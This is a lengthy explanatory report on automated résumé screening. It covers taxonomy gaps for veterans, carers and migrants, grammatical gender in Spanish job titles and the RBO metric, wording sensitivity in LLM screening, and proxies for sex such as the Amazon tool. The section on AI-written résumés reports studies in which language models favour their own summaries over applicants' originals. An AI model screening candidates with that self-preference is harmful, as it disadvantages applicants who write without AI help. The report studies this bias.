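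A title can also be on the list but in a misleading group. ESCO puts every occupation into a group of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-08), as *The Delegation Divide* (2026) describes. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that maintains ISCO, has long known of problems with these groups. *Options and Possibilities for the Future Revision of the International Standard Classification* (Hunter, 2017) lists many of them. ISCO groups people who run a bed and breakfast with domestic housekeepers. It counts people who run a small café as waiters, bartenders or cooks, depending on their main tasks. Software that compares occupations by their position in ESCO could therefore place a café owner closer to a waiter than to a manager, even if it matched her title correctly.

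Hunter notes that many countries cannot find out what members of their armed forces do and have to classify them all together, so a truck driver and a kitchen worker may get the same code. In the United States, O\*NET has separate military occupations but does not collect data on them, according to its page *Military Enlisted Tactical Operations and Air/Weapons Specialists and Crew Members, All Other*. Software that infers skills from an occupation would find none there. This could affect many people. In fiscal year 2015, 29,929 people left the US military from jobs coded "Infantry", according to a table from the Iowa Board of Regents. O\*NET's *Crosswalk Files* describes a separate file that links military job codes to civilian occupations. Vendors can use it to get around the gap, but a parser that uses only the main database will not have those links.

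Work outside formal employment is even harder to represent. In *Mapping the Unseen Economy*, Meyer, Khan and Ouahioune (2024) argue that ISCO and ESCO overlook skills from unpaid work such as caring for relatives and managing a household. Worldwide, women do 2.8 hours more of this work per day than men, so they have more to lose from the omission. The article also mentions young people who have had few paid jobs. Meyer, Khan and Ouahioune work for Tabiya, a non-profit that adds unpaid work to ESCO's terms. They warn against treating skills from unpaid work as equal to formal qualifications.

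ESCO may also lack occupations from outside Europe. *Enhancing Job Matching* (2025) raises this possibility for low- and middle-income countries, where people may also use local idioms for occupations and have qualifications with special names. A migrant could therefore have years of relevant experience under a title that the software cannot match well. O\*NET has gaps too, including in agriculture, where *The Delegation Divide* found that it lists few tasks.

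A new occupation is missing from a standard list until someone updates it. By 2017, Hunter was asking whether ISCO needed categories for online content moderators and search engine specialists. The European Commission's *ESCO v1.2.1*, a minor update from December 2025, improved translations and links. Such updates generally do not add occupations, while larger ones do, though not equally for every field. The previous larger update, version 1.2, concentrated on the green and digital transition, according to Tena's *ASSETs+ has contributed to the new version of the European classification* (2024). Some countries revise their lists more quickly. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Consultation draft* proposes new occupations for March 2027, less than three years after the 2024 edition.

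Even when an occupation is on the list, software may have seen few examples of it. *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024) tested a model that assigns standard codes to occupations in historical records. Its accuracy declined for rarer occupations but was close to 90% for the rarest. So a model built for the purpose doesn't have to make many errors on rare occupations.

None of these sources measured whether hiring software misreads the titles of veterans, migrants or carers more often than other people's. To find out, researchers would need to know how often each group holds jobs that the taxonomy covers poorly and how often the software then misreads their titles. InfoJobs could not have checked this for migrants because it stored only sex and age. The audit of the commercial parser had candidates' ages but compared errors only by sex, region and résumé length.

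## Does the grammatical gender of a job title change the ranking?

Even a job title that a taxonomy covers well can affect a ranking if it has masculine and feminine forms. Dana Keller and a man in the same job would both be clerks on an English résumé, but on a Spanish one she would be an "administrativa" and he would be an "administrativo". If software treats these as different titles, it can rank a woman and a man with identical careers differently. Researchers test for this by changing only the gender of the title and comparing the rankings.

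### Why "abogado" and "abogada" get different embeddings

The Spanish words "abogado" and "abogada" both mean "lawyer", but an embedding model receives them as different strings and learns where to place each one from the texts in which it occurs. Those texts differ because Spanish speakers use "abogado" for men and often for lawyers in general, while "abogada" nearly always refers to a woman. The embedding of "abogada" can therefore reflect associations with women in the training texts, as well as associations with law.

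Part of the difference between masculine and feminine job titles is only grammatical. The Spanish word for table, "mesa", is feminine, but people don't think of tables as female. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) uses nouns for inanimate things to estimate how grammatical gender shifts an embedding. It then checks, on 100 Spanish and 100 French pairs of occupations, whether words for people keep the information about whether someone is a man or a woman. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) similarly aimed to remove bias from embeddings without removing the grammar.

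*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) examined BERT, the model InfoJobs uses, and found that a feminine suffix moved a profession's embedding to the female side regardless of the pronoun or the stereotype. A job title on a résumé rarely appears in a sentence, so its ending may be the only cue to gender. InfoJobs lists both forms of every title, but a system that ranks by distance between embeddings has no such list to correct this effect.

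### A test with paired titles

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025), García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues built test sets in Spanish, German, French and Portuguese from English job titles already labelled to show which ones match. Google Translate usually picks the stereotypical gender when given a title alone, so they translated each title in two sentences, such as "He is: lawyer." and "She is: lawyer.", and kept only the title from each translation. If the two translated titles were the same, as with the Portuguese "analista de dados" (data analyst), they labelled the title neutral.

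The researchers corrected only the Spanish translations by hand, so in the other languages a mistranslation can look like an effect of gender. If the program turned the feminine version of a title into a different occupation, the ranking would change for that reason alone.

The researchers used 104 occupations in each language as queries, the titles that the software searches with. They ran the masculine and feminine forms of each query against a list of masculine titles, then against a list of feminine titles. Both lists also contained the neutral titles, which made about 2,600 titles in Spanish. They tested five multilingual embedding models without further training: two sizes of Multilingual E5, two versions of the Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), and MiniLM. All five are small and fairly old, and the researchers chose them partly because companies could realistically run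 them.

### How the overlap score works

They compared each pair of rankings by rank-biased overlap (RBO). The calculation goes down both lists together. At each depth d, it takes the share of the top d titles that the lists have in common, called the agreement A(d). García-Sardiña and colleagues average the agreement over all k depths:

RBO = [A(1) + A(2) + … + A(k)] / k

Suppose the masculine query returns "lawyer, litigator, intern" and the feminine query returns "lawyer, intern, litigator". The top titles agree, so A(1) is 1. The top two share one title, so A(2) is 1/2, and A(3) is 1 because both lists contain the same three titles. The score is 2.5/3, or 0.83. If the feminine query had instead returned "litigator, lawyer, intern", the agreements would be 0, 1 and 1, and the score would be 0.67.

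The paper gives 0.5 as the lowest possible score, for a list compared with its reverse. This is correct for lists of two or three titles, but with four the score is 0.42. When a list of k titles is reversed, the top halves of the two lists have nothing in common, so the agreement is 0 down to the middle. Below that, the top d titles of the two lists share 2d − k titles, so the agreement is 2 − k/d. As the list gets longer, the average over all depths approaches 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31.

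Two unrelated orders score about 0.5 by chance, because their expected agreement at depth d is d/k, which averages to just over 0.5 in a long list. A score of 0.90 is therefore 80% of the way from an unrelated order to an identical one, so the change in ranking is larger than it first appears.

The formula also differs from standard RBO, which gives the first depths more weight. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define it as:

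RBO = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The persistence parameter p lies between 0 and 1, and a small p concentrates the weight at the top. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths receive 65% of the weight. García-Sardiña and colleagues describe these shrinking weights in their text, but their formula weights all depths equally. A title near the top still counts somewhat more, because it is included in the agreement calculation at every later depth.

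The choice of formula matters a great deal for long lists. Suppose the feminine query returned the same top 20 titles as the masculine one but in random order, and the other 2,600 or so stayed in place. This change would matter to a recruiter who reads only the first page, but the equal-weight formula would still give about 0.996, while standard RBO with p = 0.9 would give about 0.44.

The RBO score that unrelated rankings get by chance also varies. In *Average Rank-Biased Overlap between independent rankings*, Dragnev simulated unrelated rankings of 1,000 items and got scores of about 0.01 with p = 0.9 and 0.10 with p = 0.99. An RBO score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its formula and the length of the lists.

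### Which form gets the better ranking?

Across the models and languages, average RBO ranged from 0.89 to 0.95 on the masculine lists and from 0.83 to 0.95 on the feminine lists. RBO measures how much the order changed but not which query got better results, so the accuracy scores (MAP) are also needed. These are the MAP scores for Spanish, the language with corrected translations.

| Model | RBO, masculine list | RBO, feminine list | MAP on masculine list: masculine / feminine query | MAP on feminine list: masculine / feminine query |
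|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 base | 0.906 | 0.876 | 0.485 / 0.462 | 0.462 / 0.473 |
| E5 large | 0.911 | 0.868 | 0.486 / 0.464 | 0.470 / 0.466 |
| USE, smaller | 0.908 | 0.904 | 0.478 / 0.449 | 0.439 / 0.470 |
| USE, larger | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.462 / 0.431 | 0.418 / 0.454 |
| MiniLM | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.446 / 0.425 | 0.415 / 0.445 |

In Spanish, the query generally did better when its grammatical gender matched that of the list. The masculine query did better on the masculine list with all five models, and the feminine query did better on the feminine list with four of the five. If an employer advertises for an "abogado", the software might therefore favour applicants who call themselves "abogado" over those who call themselves "abogada", and vice versa. This would hurt women more often if employers mostly use the masculine form.

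In the other three languages, the masculine query also did better than the feminine one on the feminine lists in 13 of 15 cases. The models may have learned the masculine forms better, or Google Translate may have made more mistakes with the feminine forms.

Comparisons between languages are less reliable because the paper does not say whether the averages include neutral titles, which always score 1 because their two queries are identical. Of the 104 French queries, 44 were neutral, compared with five of the German ones. E5 base scored 0.927 in French and 0.890 in German on the masculine lists. If those averages include the neutral titles, the titles with two forms scored about 0.87 in French and 0.88 in German, and the apparent French advantage disappears.

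García-Sardiña and colleagues argue that scores several points below 1 mean gender significantly affects the top of the list. The scores can't show this, because the first 20 depths make up less than 1% of the average. Their best evidence is the example of "lawyer", the Spanish query with the lowest RBO under E5 base. They compared the top 20 results for "abogado" and "abogada" from the masculine list. "Abogado" brought up two titles for associates or assistants, and the rest were mostly legal specialisms. "Abogada" brought up eight titles for associates, assistants or interns, as well as "urbanista" (town planner). Only ten titles appeared in both top 20s.

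The feminine query may have returned more junior posts because of how the words matched, rather than because the model associates women lawyers with junior work. All 20 results for the masculine query contain the word "abogado", compared with 11 for the feminine query. "Abogada" had no exact match in the list of masculine titles, so the model may have relied more on general closeness to legal work, which includes assistants and interns. Repeating the query on the feminine list would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report those results. Either way, software that recommended jobs from this list would show a woman more junior posts than a man. This example is the worst of the Spanish pairs, so most titles presumably changed less.

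### From titles to whole résumés

Both editions of TalentCLEF, which several of the same researchers organise, have included a gender test. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2025) describes the first edition, in which teams matched job titles taken from real applications. Professional linguists translated the titles into Spanish and German, with masculine and feminine forms. Average RBO across the two languages ranged from 0.780 to 1.000. The two most accurate teams, AlexU-NLP and TechWolf, scored 0.976 and 0.971 without any measures against gender bias. Both had trained their models on job titles, which may have taught the models to treat the two forms as synonyms.

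Two teams scored exactly 1. Ixa translated every title into English, which removed the gendered endings, but it had the lowest accuracy of all, with a MAP of 0.171. NLPnorth, the team of Zhang and van der Goot, reached a MAP of 0.469. The organisers attribute its perfect stability to its classifier. However, the entry's accuracy over four languages matches that of the team's instructed embedding model, not its classifier, so it is unclear why the rankings were identical.

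In 2026 the teams ranked whole résumés. According to TalentCLEF's *Description of the Corpus*, language models translated the Spanish versions from English and people checked them. For the gender test, the organisers changed only gendered details such as names and job titles. Among the teams, average RBO ranged from 0.696 for VerbaNex to 0.990 for classum. The organisers' baseline scored 0.785.

VerbaNex's low score may be partly due to the length of its lists. *VerbaNex at TalentCLEF 2026* (Moreno, Martínez-Santos and Puertas, 2026) describes a system that keeps only the top 100 of the 476 résumés. Two such lists can contain different people, which cannot happen when both lists include every résumé.

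Seven teams and the baseline have the same submission number in the accuracy and gender results, so their two results can be compared directly. The average RBO also includes a test with English vacancies and Spanish résumés.

| Team | MAP | Average RBO | RBO, English | RBO, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QTPride | 0.663 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.898 |
| bipboopbipboop | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
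| Skillberg.app | 0.650 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| ui-nlp | 0.626 | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.829 |
| DevoMatcher | 0.599 | 0.909 | 0.949 | 0.911 |
| HR_NLP | 0.561 | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.954 |
| UBCS | 0.491 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Baseline | 0.383 | 0.785 | 0.792 | 0.784 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to stability here. QTPride came second for accuracy but was less stable than HR_NLP, which was much less accurate. The two aims don't have to conflict, though. Classum's most stable entry came first at matching English vacancies with Spanish résumés, with a MAP of 0.704, although it was not the entry that won the main accuracy ranking.

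Gasco and colleagues suggest that classum's rankings were stable because it extracted profiles of skills and tasks, which reduced the influence of names and titles, and because it combined many models. Extraction alone can't explain the stability, since QTPride used it too, but QTPride also ranked by full text, which may have restored the influence of names and titles.

### Why a stable ranking can still be unfair

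The organisers' view seems to have changed. In 2025 they wrote that systems with identical results for both genders made "genuinely fair" predictions. In 2026 they described high RBO only as evidence of robustness to the particular changes they had made. The 2026 description is better, because a program that sorted résumés by file number would also score 1. In the competition's 2026 plan, they nevertheless promised to recognise the model with the best "bias control", as measured by RBO.

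The order of candidates can also stay the same even when software penalizes feminine titles. Suppose it scores four candidates 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, then deducts 0.08 from anyone with a feminine title. If a test compares a list of all masculine titles with a list of all feminine titles, the order is the same and RBO is 1. Now suppose the first and third candidates are women with feminine titles and the others are men with masculine titles. The women's scores drop to 0.82 and 0.72, and each woman falls behind a man she would have outranked without the deduction. An audit needs lists that mix masculine and feminine titles to detect this penalty, and should also check how often each group reaches the top.

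A ranking can be unstable without being biased against women. RBO falls by the same amount whether a change helps women or harms them, and the changes may cancel out over many vacancies. Some changes may have nothing to do with gender, since replacing one man's name with another man's might also reorder the list. The overview reports no such comparison, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap between 0.88 and 1 is due to gender.

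### Non-binary forms and English titles

These tests covered only masculine and feminine forms. Some Spanish speakers use "abogade" for a non-binary lawyer, and some German writers put a colon before the feminine suffix, as in "Student:in". García-Sardiña and colleagues could not generate such titles because translating "They are: lawyer." produces a plural. These forms are probably rare in training texts, so a model has had less chance to learn that they name the same occupation. A lookup in a list with two forms per title would not find them. Nobody has measured how these forms affect a candidate's rank.

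English has few gendered titles, such as "waitress", so results for Spanish pairs like "abogado" and "abogada" don't apply to it directly. Yet the 2026 rankings were hardly more stable in English, with a mean RBO over the 11 teams and the baseline of 0.888, compared with 0.883 in Spanish. If gendered titles were the main cause of the changes, the difference would probably be larger. Names probably account for much of the effect in English and perhaps in Spanish too, but the organisers changed names and titles together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Rankings were least stable when systems ranked Spanish résumés for English vacancies, with a mean of 0.846, which could affect multinational employers that advertise in English.

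A model can also associate an English job title with men or women when the title itself doesn't indicate gender. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited six embedding models, some from the E5 family, on two English benchmarks. One of these, Bias-in-Bios, contains short biographies of people in different occupations. Knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, significantly increased the measured bias on Bias-in-Bios, while training for yes-or-no classification did not change it significantly. A vendor could therefore increase a model's gender bias by adapting it to recruitment, even if the job titles stay the same.

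## Does the wording of the same skills change a candidate's rank?

Spanish grammar determines the ending of a job title, but applicants choose most of the other words on their résumés. Two people may describe the same skill differently, and hiring software can rank one above the other for that reason alone. This puts a group at a disadvantage only if its members use the lower-scoring wording more often than other applicants do. Researchers know much less about how groups write than about how wording affects software rankings.

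### Filters that search for exact terms

Suppose the accounts payable vacancy requires "account reconciliation", which Dana Keller's résumé only implies. Another candidate with the same experience copies the phrase from the advert. A filter that searches for the exact phrase passes him and rejects her. It would also reject someone who wrote "matched the ledger to the bank statement", which means the same thing.

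A taxonomy helps only if it lists the applicant's phrase as a synonym. Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues note that soft skills are particularly hard to standardise, because people describe them differently depending on their experience and background.

Employers knew by 2020 that their hiring filters were too strict. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report by Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, reports a survey of 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in early 2020. About 63% of the employers used software to manage recruitment. Of these, 88% said it filtered out people who "could successfully perform the job, but don't fit the exact criteria" for high-skilled jobs, and 94% said the same for middle-skilled jobs, counting those who answered "sometimes".

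These are executives' opinions, and the researchers did not run any résumés through the software. The question gave a lack of professional experience as its example, so executives who answered "yes" could have had in mind candidates who really lacked what the employer had asked for. The report also estimates that the United States has 27 million "hidden workers", but this figure comes from a model based on labour statistics, not a count of people whom software rejected, and 63% of these workers are part-time workers who could work full time. The survey therefore can't show how often wording caused a rejection, although 62% of the hidden workers surveyed said that less jargon in job descriptions would help them find work.

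### Rewriting résumés without changing the evidence

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to keep each candidate's skills fixed. Chen and Xiao (2026) did this in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, using 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations from O\*NET. They wrote a scoring guide for each occupation, then created two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for it. The candidates differed in skills, years of experience and achievements.

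Each candidate had a résumé in bullet points and four rewritten versions. One version added repetitive summary sentences, and another turned the bullets into paragraphs. A third had the smooth style of AI writing, and the fourth imitated the jumbled text software produces when it copies a complicated layout. An automatic check removed any version that had lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill, and 505 of the 510 résumés passed.

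Each system scored every résumé separately, and Chen and Xiao then compared the scores in pairs. Validity is the share of pairs in which the better candidate scored higher, counting only pairs where one candidate was known to be better. The flip rate is the share of comparisons whose result changed when both résumés switched from bullet points to the same new version.

| System | Validity | Flip rate |
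|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 48.8% | 4.0% |
| TF–IDF (keywords) | 47.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.5% | 37.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B was the best at recognising the stronger candidate, yet rewriting changed 29.6% of its decisions. The format of the instructions explains only part of this. When Chen and Xiao switched from plain text to the chat format that the model was trained on, its validity in recognising the stronger candidate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, but the share of decisions that rewriting changed fell only from 35.7% to 29.6%.

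BM25 and TF–IDF score a résumé by the words it shares with the scoring guide, giving more weight to rare words. They were far more stable but put fewer than half of the known pairs in the right order. Ties count as failures, so a method that often gives equal scores can score below chance. Chen and Xiao warn against treating the low flip rates as evidence for keyword matching, because their rewrites deliberately kept many of the guide's phrases. If a rewrite had replaced "account reconciliation" with "matched the ledger to the bank statement", a keyword method would have missed the skill, though a language model might have recognised it. The test therefore omits the kind of rewording that most harms Keller under an exact-term filter.

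A flip can correct an earlier error, and the formula also counts a change from a tie to a lead, so not every flip is a mistake. Chen and Xiao used 255 pairs, which is the number of possible pairs with six candidates in each of 17 occupations, so a fifth of the pairs were between candidates of the same standard. Even if all of those pairs had flipped, Llama-3.1-8B would still have changed about 12% of its decisions on the other pairs.

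The flip rate also doesn't show which style scores higher. Suppose Keller scores 72 and her rival 70, and a model adds five points to any résumé polished with AI. If both use AI, they score 77 and 75, and their order stays the same. If only the rival does, he outranks her, 75 to 72. Chen and Xiao always rewrote both résumés in the same way, so a model could have a flip rate of zero and still penalise everyone who writes without help.

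The breakdown of changed decisions by type of rewrite covers one model, Qwen2.5-7B. A jumbled layout changed 47.2% of its decisions, AI polish 40.4%, paragraph format 38.0% and repetitive summaries 25.2%. Qwen was not clearly better than the keyword methods at finding the stronger candidate, so results for other models may differ.

### Do larger models have the same problem?

The six language models in that test are small, open and by now old. Castleman, Shen and colleagues also tested larger ones in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). They used language models to write résumés for real job adverts, then showed the résumés in pairs to the model being tested, which could choose one or declare a tie. In some pairs, one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus one to three more. In others, the qualifications were identical, but the researchers had reworded the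 résumés and added different cues to race and sex. These are the results for software engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better-qualified candidate | Declared a tie between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |

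Llama 3.1 8B did badly here too, but the three strongest models nearly always rated reworded candidates as equal. Since these models are more than a year old, Chen and Xiao's flip rates are probably a poor guide to how the best current models behave. The low scores are harder to interpret than the high ones, because a model that rated one of two equal candidates higher may have responded to the cues rather than the wording. Llama 3.3 70B's 96% is also less impressive than it looks, since the model rated candidates as tied in 26% of the pairs where one was better.

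The strong results were weaker in some cases. GPT-5 recognised 84% of ties for nurse practitioners. Claude Sonnet 4's score for software engineers fell from 95% to 72% after a language model rephrased the researchers' instructions, so the employer's wording can matter as well as the applicant's. Real rankings are also a harder test in one respect, because software that scores thousands of résumés separately and then sorts them has to put one of two equal candidates first, and a small difference due to wording can decide which.

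### Do language models prefer AI-written résumés?

Many applicants now use a language model to write or polish their résumés, and the employer may use the same model to assess them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether using the same model gives applicants an advantage. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before such models were common. For each résumé, each of nine models wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the text, then chose between its own summary and the original. When choosing, the model was given only the two summaries and no job description.

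Xu and colleagues measured each model's preference for its own summary as the share of choices that went to the model's summary minus the share that went to the person's. After they adjusted for length, tone and other features of the text, the five larger models scored between 67 and 82 percentage points. GPT-4o scored highest, at 82, which means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the person's 9%.

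To check whether the models chose their own summaries simply because they write better ones than most people do, the researchers had 18 people judge a sample of the pairs without knowing who had written each summary. The three models in this check tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the original. The preference persisted, though it was usually weaker, when the models only polished the applicant's own summary.

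The evidence that models favour their own writing over that of other models is less clear. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference either way. When human judgements were used as the standard, none of the three models significantly favoured itself over another. Much of the effect may therefore be a general preference for AI-written text, in which case an applicant would not need to guess which model the employer uses.

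Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates each appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, and competed for four interviews. The AI-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting, Keller's field, had some of the largest gaps. The advantage could be much smaller in a real pool, where candidates also differ in their qualifications and a model that compares whole résumés with a vacancy has more information than a summary provides.

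Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 points to 61 and Llama's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models and taking a majority vote reduced them to 30 and 23. But replacing the small models with two coin tosses would also have halved the preference, because both tosses would go against the large model, and so outvote it, a quarter of the time. The vote may therefore have also made decisions worse, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether it still picked the better candidate.

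In the closest later check, Castleman and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude were not necessarily better at judging résumés they wrote themselves. Both résumés in each pair came from the same model and neither came from a person, so this isn't a replication.

### Do groups describe the same skills differently?

How much wording lowers a group's chance of being shortlisted depends on how differently the groups write. Suppose 40% of applicants with polished résumés reach the shortlist and 25% of equally qualified applicants with plain ones do. If 70% of group A and 40% of group B polish their résumés, the selection rates are 35.5% and 31%, and the impact ratio is 0.87. If both groups polish equally often, the ratio is 1. It would fall to 0.63 only if everyone in group A and nobody in group B polished their résumés.

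The best evidence on how groups differ in describing their skills concerns women and men in software engineering. *Missing Women in Tech* (Murciano-Goroff, 2021) compared the programming languages people listed on a recruiting site with code they had published, which gave a measure of skill that did not depend on the résumé. Women were 11.07% less likely than men to list a language they had used, and differences in education, occupation and programming experience did not explain the gap. Recruiters paid close attention to listed skills but did not adjust for this gap.

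This difference is in what people leave out, which may be harder for software to correct than a difference in wording. If a filter required one language and everyone had used it, the impact ratio for women would be 0.89. With three required languages, it could fall to about 0.70 if the omissions were independent. The study did not observe such a filter. Recruiters on the site could not search by self-listed skills, and they saw a separate list of languages that the site had verified from published code. The profiles date from 2015, and only 7.4% belonged to women.

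The evidence on style is weaker. *Resume Gap* describes a study of tech résumés in which men more often listed job details in bullet points, while women more often wrote a narrative. According to WomenTech Network, the women's résumés averaged 745 words and the men's 414. Neither account shows that the women and men had the same skills, and it is unclear which style software would favour. The extra length may help software extract information, but a narrative may be harder to divide into fields.

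Women might also lose out if they describe their abilities more cautiously than men do. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave language models pairs of interview answers with the same content, one hedged and one confident, and the models scored the hedged ones lower. The effect may be smaller for résumés, which consist mostly of short statements of fact and leave little room for phrases like "I think".

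The evidence on migrants and people who write in a second language is indirect. A bookkeeper who moves from Britain to the United States may write "purchase ledger" where American employers write "accounts payable", and an exact-term filter would miss the match. Nobody has counted how often this happens. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), a language model gave anonymised interview transcripts from India lower scores than transcripts from Britain on all four measures. The transcripts came from different people, so their content could have differed as well as their wording. A better test would compare descriptions of the same candidate's experience by writers with different first languages.

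Veterans are a common example of applicants whose skills are missed because of how they are described. Fuller and colleagues describe how software could reject a veteran who has the skills but lacks the civilian credential, though they report no such case. In their survey, the barrier most strongly linked to veterans was "employer actions", a category that covered matters such as workplace adjustments, equipment and flexible roles, but not résumé filters. There is even less evidence on older workers. They may use outdated terms, but none of these studies compares how older and younger people describe the same skill.

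There is better evidence that jobseekers are hired less often without writing help. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, ran an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labour market. A randomly chosen group received automatic suggestions on spelling and grammar. Employers hired them 8% more often than the others and, according to the journal abstract, at 10% higher wages. Some of this gain may have come from employers hiring them instead of jobseekers without the help, if both groups competed for the same work. The 2023 working paper discloses that two of the three researchers consult for the marketplace.

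The experiment measured hiring by employers, so it does not show how ranking software treats unpolished résumés. It also did not compare rich and poor applicants. Chatbots have since made writing help cheap or free, so the gap may now depend more on who uses these tools than on money.

### Is clear writing part of the job?

An employer could reply that a well-written résumé deserves a higher rank. Someone who writes product manuals has to write clearly, and even Keller has to explain to suppliers why their invoices are wrong. For such jobs, a résumé's wording may indicate ability, and software that ignored it would lose useful information.

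The writing experiment offers a way to test this. If clear writing were mainly a sign of ability, the spelling and grammar suggestions would have made weak applicants look strong, and the employers who hired them should have been disappointed. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that these employers were less satisfied. They propose in a working paper that better writing makes ability easier for employers to see, rather than being a signal of ability itself. If so, an unclear résumé can hide a good candidate, and employers benefit from looking past the writing. However, the result is an average across one online market, so writing could still matter a great deal in some jobs.

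Keyword matching can overrate applicants who lack a skill and miss applicants who have it. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs complete an interview with an AI system, then randomly assigned them to recruiters who did or did not see the interview report. All the recruiters saw the résumé and a keyword-based match score. Those with the report chose candidates with weaker match scores, yet 46% of their choices passed a final interview with a manager who did not know which group they came from, compared with 29% for the other recruiters. The difference is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1 to 34 percentage points), and two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interviews. In a second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required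 skill but could not show any proficiency in it.

The employer's argument also doesn't justify some of the effects of wording. Text that a parser has jumbled is no evidence of how the applicant writes, yet jumbled layout changed more of Qwen's decisions than any other rewrite. A summary written by a chatbot is weak evidence of the applicant's own writing, yet the models in Xu and colleagues' study chose such summaries even when people found the original clearer. An employer who needs a good writer would learn more from a short writing task that every candidate does under the same conditions.

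## Can titles and skill terms stand in for sex, race or age?

Software can read every term on a résumé correctly and still rank one group lower, because some terms are more common in that group than in others. A term that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy, and job titles can be strong ones. In the InfoJobs comparison, women held 424 of the 485 cashier jobs, so a program that guessed "woman" for every cashier would have been right 87% of the time.

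### How a model learns to penalise a term

Suppose an employer trains a model on 1,000 past applicants for accounting jobs, half of them women. The men and women had the same qualifications, but recruiters hired 30% of the men and 20% of the women. The employer deletes names and sex from the data. Netball appears on the résumés of 150 women and 10 men. Among applicants of the same sex, recruiters hired those who played netball at the same rate as those who didn't.

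The model has only the terms to go on. Recruiters hired 33 of the 160 netball players (30 women and three men), or 20.6%, and 217 of the other 840 applicants, or 25.8%. A common type of model, logistic regression, gives each term a weight and adds up the weights:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of being hired, b is a constant, and each x is 1 if the term is on the résumé and 0 if not. If netball is the only term, training sets its weight to ln[(33/127) / (217/623)], or about −0.29. The model lowers the score of anyone who mentions netball, including the ten men, although netball never influenced a decision.

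If the employer had left sex in the data, the model would have given "netball" a weight of zero and put the whole penalty on sex. Deleting sex shifts part of the penalty to terms correlated with it. One such term reproduces only a little of the original gap, but a model with thousands of terms can combine many weak clues to an applicant's sex. More accurate parsing doesn't help here, because a parser that missed the word "netball" would have spared applicants who listed it the penalty.

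If recruiters had hired men and women at the same rate, the model would have given netball no weight, even if nine in ten applicants were men. But some software rewards résumés for resembling those of existing staff. If most of the staff are men, terms that women use more often will be rare in the staff's résumés and will earn fewer points. Goodman argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that such software is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

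### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known example comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources. According to the report, Amazon began building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. A team created 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms. They trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

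The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants had, such as writing code in various languages. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

By 2015, Amazon realised that its hiring tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It edited the programs to treat certain terms neutrally, but Reuters's sources said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. It told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

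Amazon published no data, so outsiders can't tell how much the word "women's" lowered a rating, whether women still got lower ratings after the edits, or whether anyone lost a job. It is also unclear what the models learned to predict. Dastin attributes the bias to the large majority of men among past applicants, but that would explain it only if the models rewarded resemblance to past résumés. If they compared successful applicants with rejected ones, recruiters had probably hired women at a lower rate than men. Chance may also have played a part, since about 2,500 of 50,000 terms with no connection to hiring would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. That might also help explain the poor recommendations.

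### Recognising a surgeon

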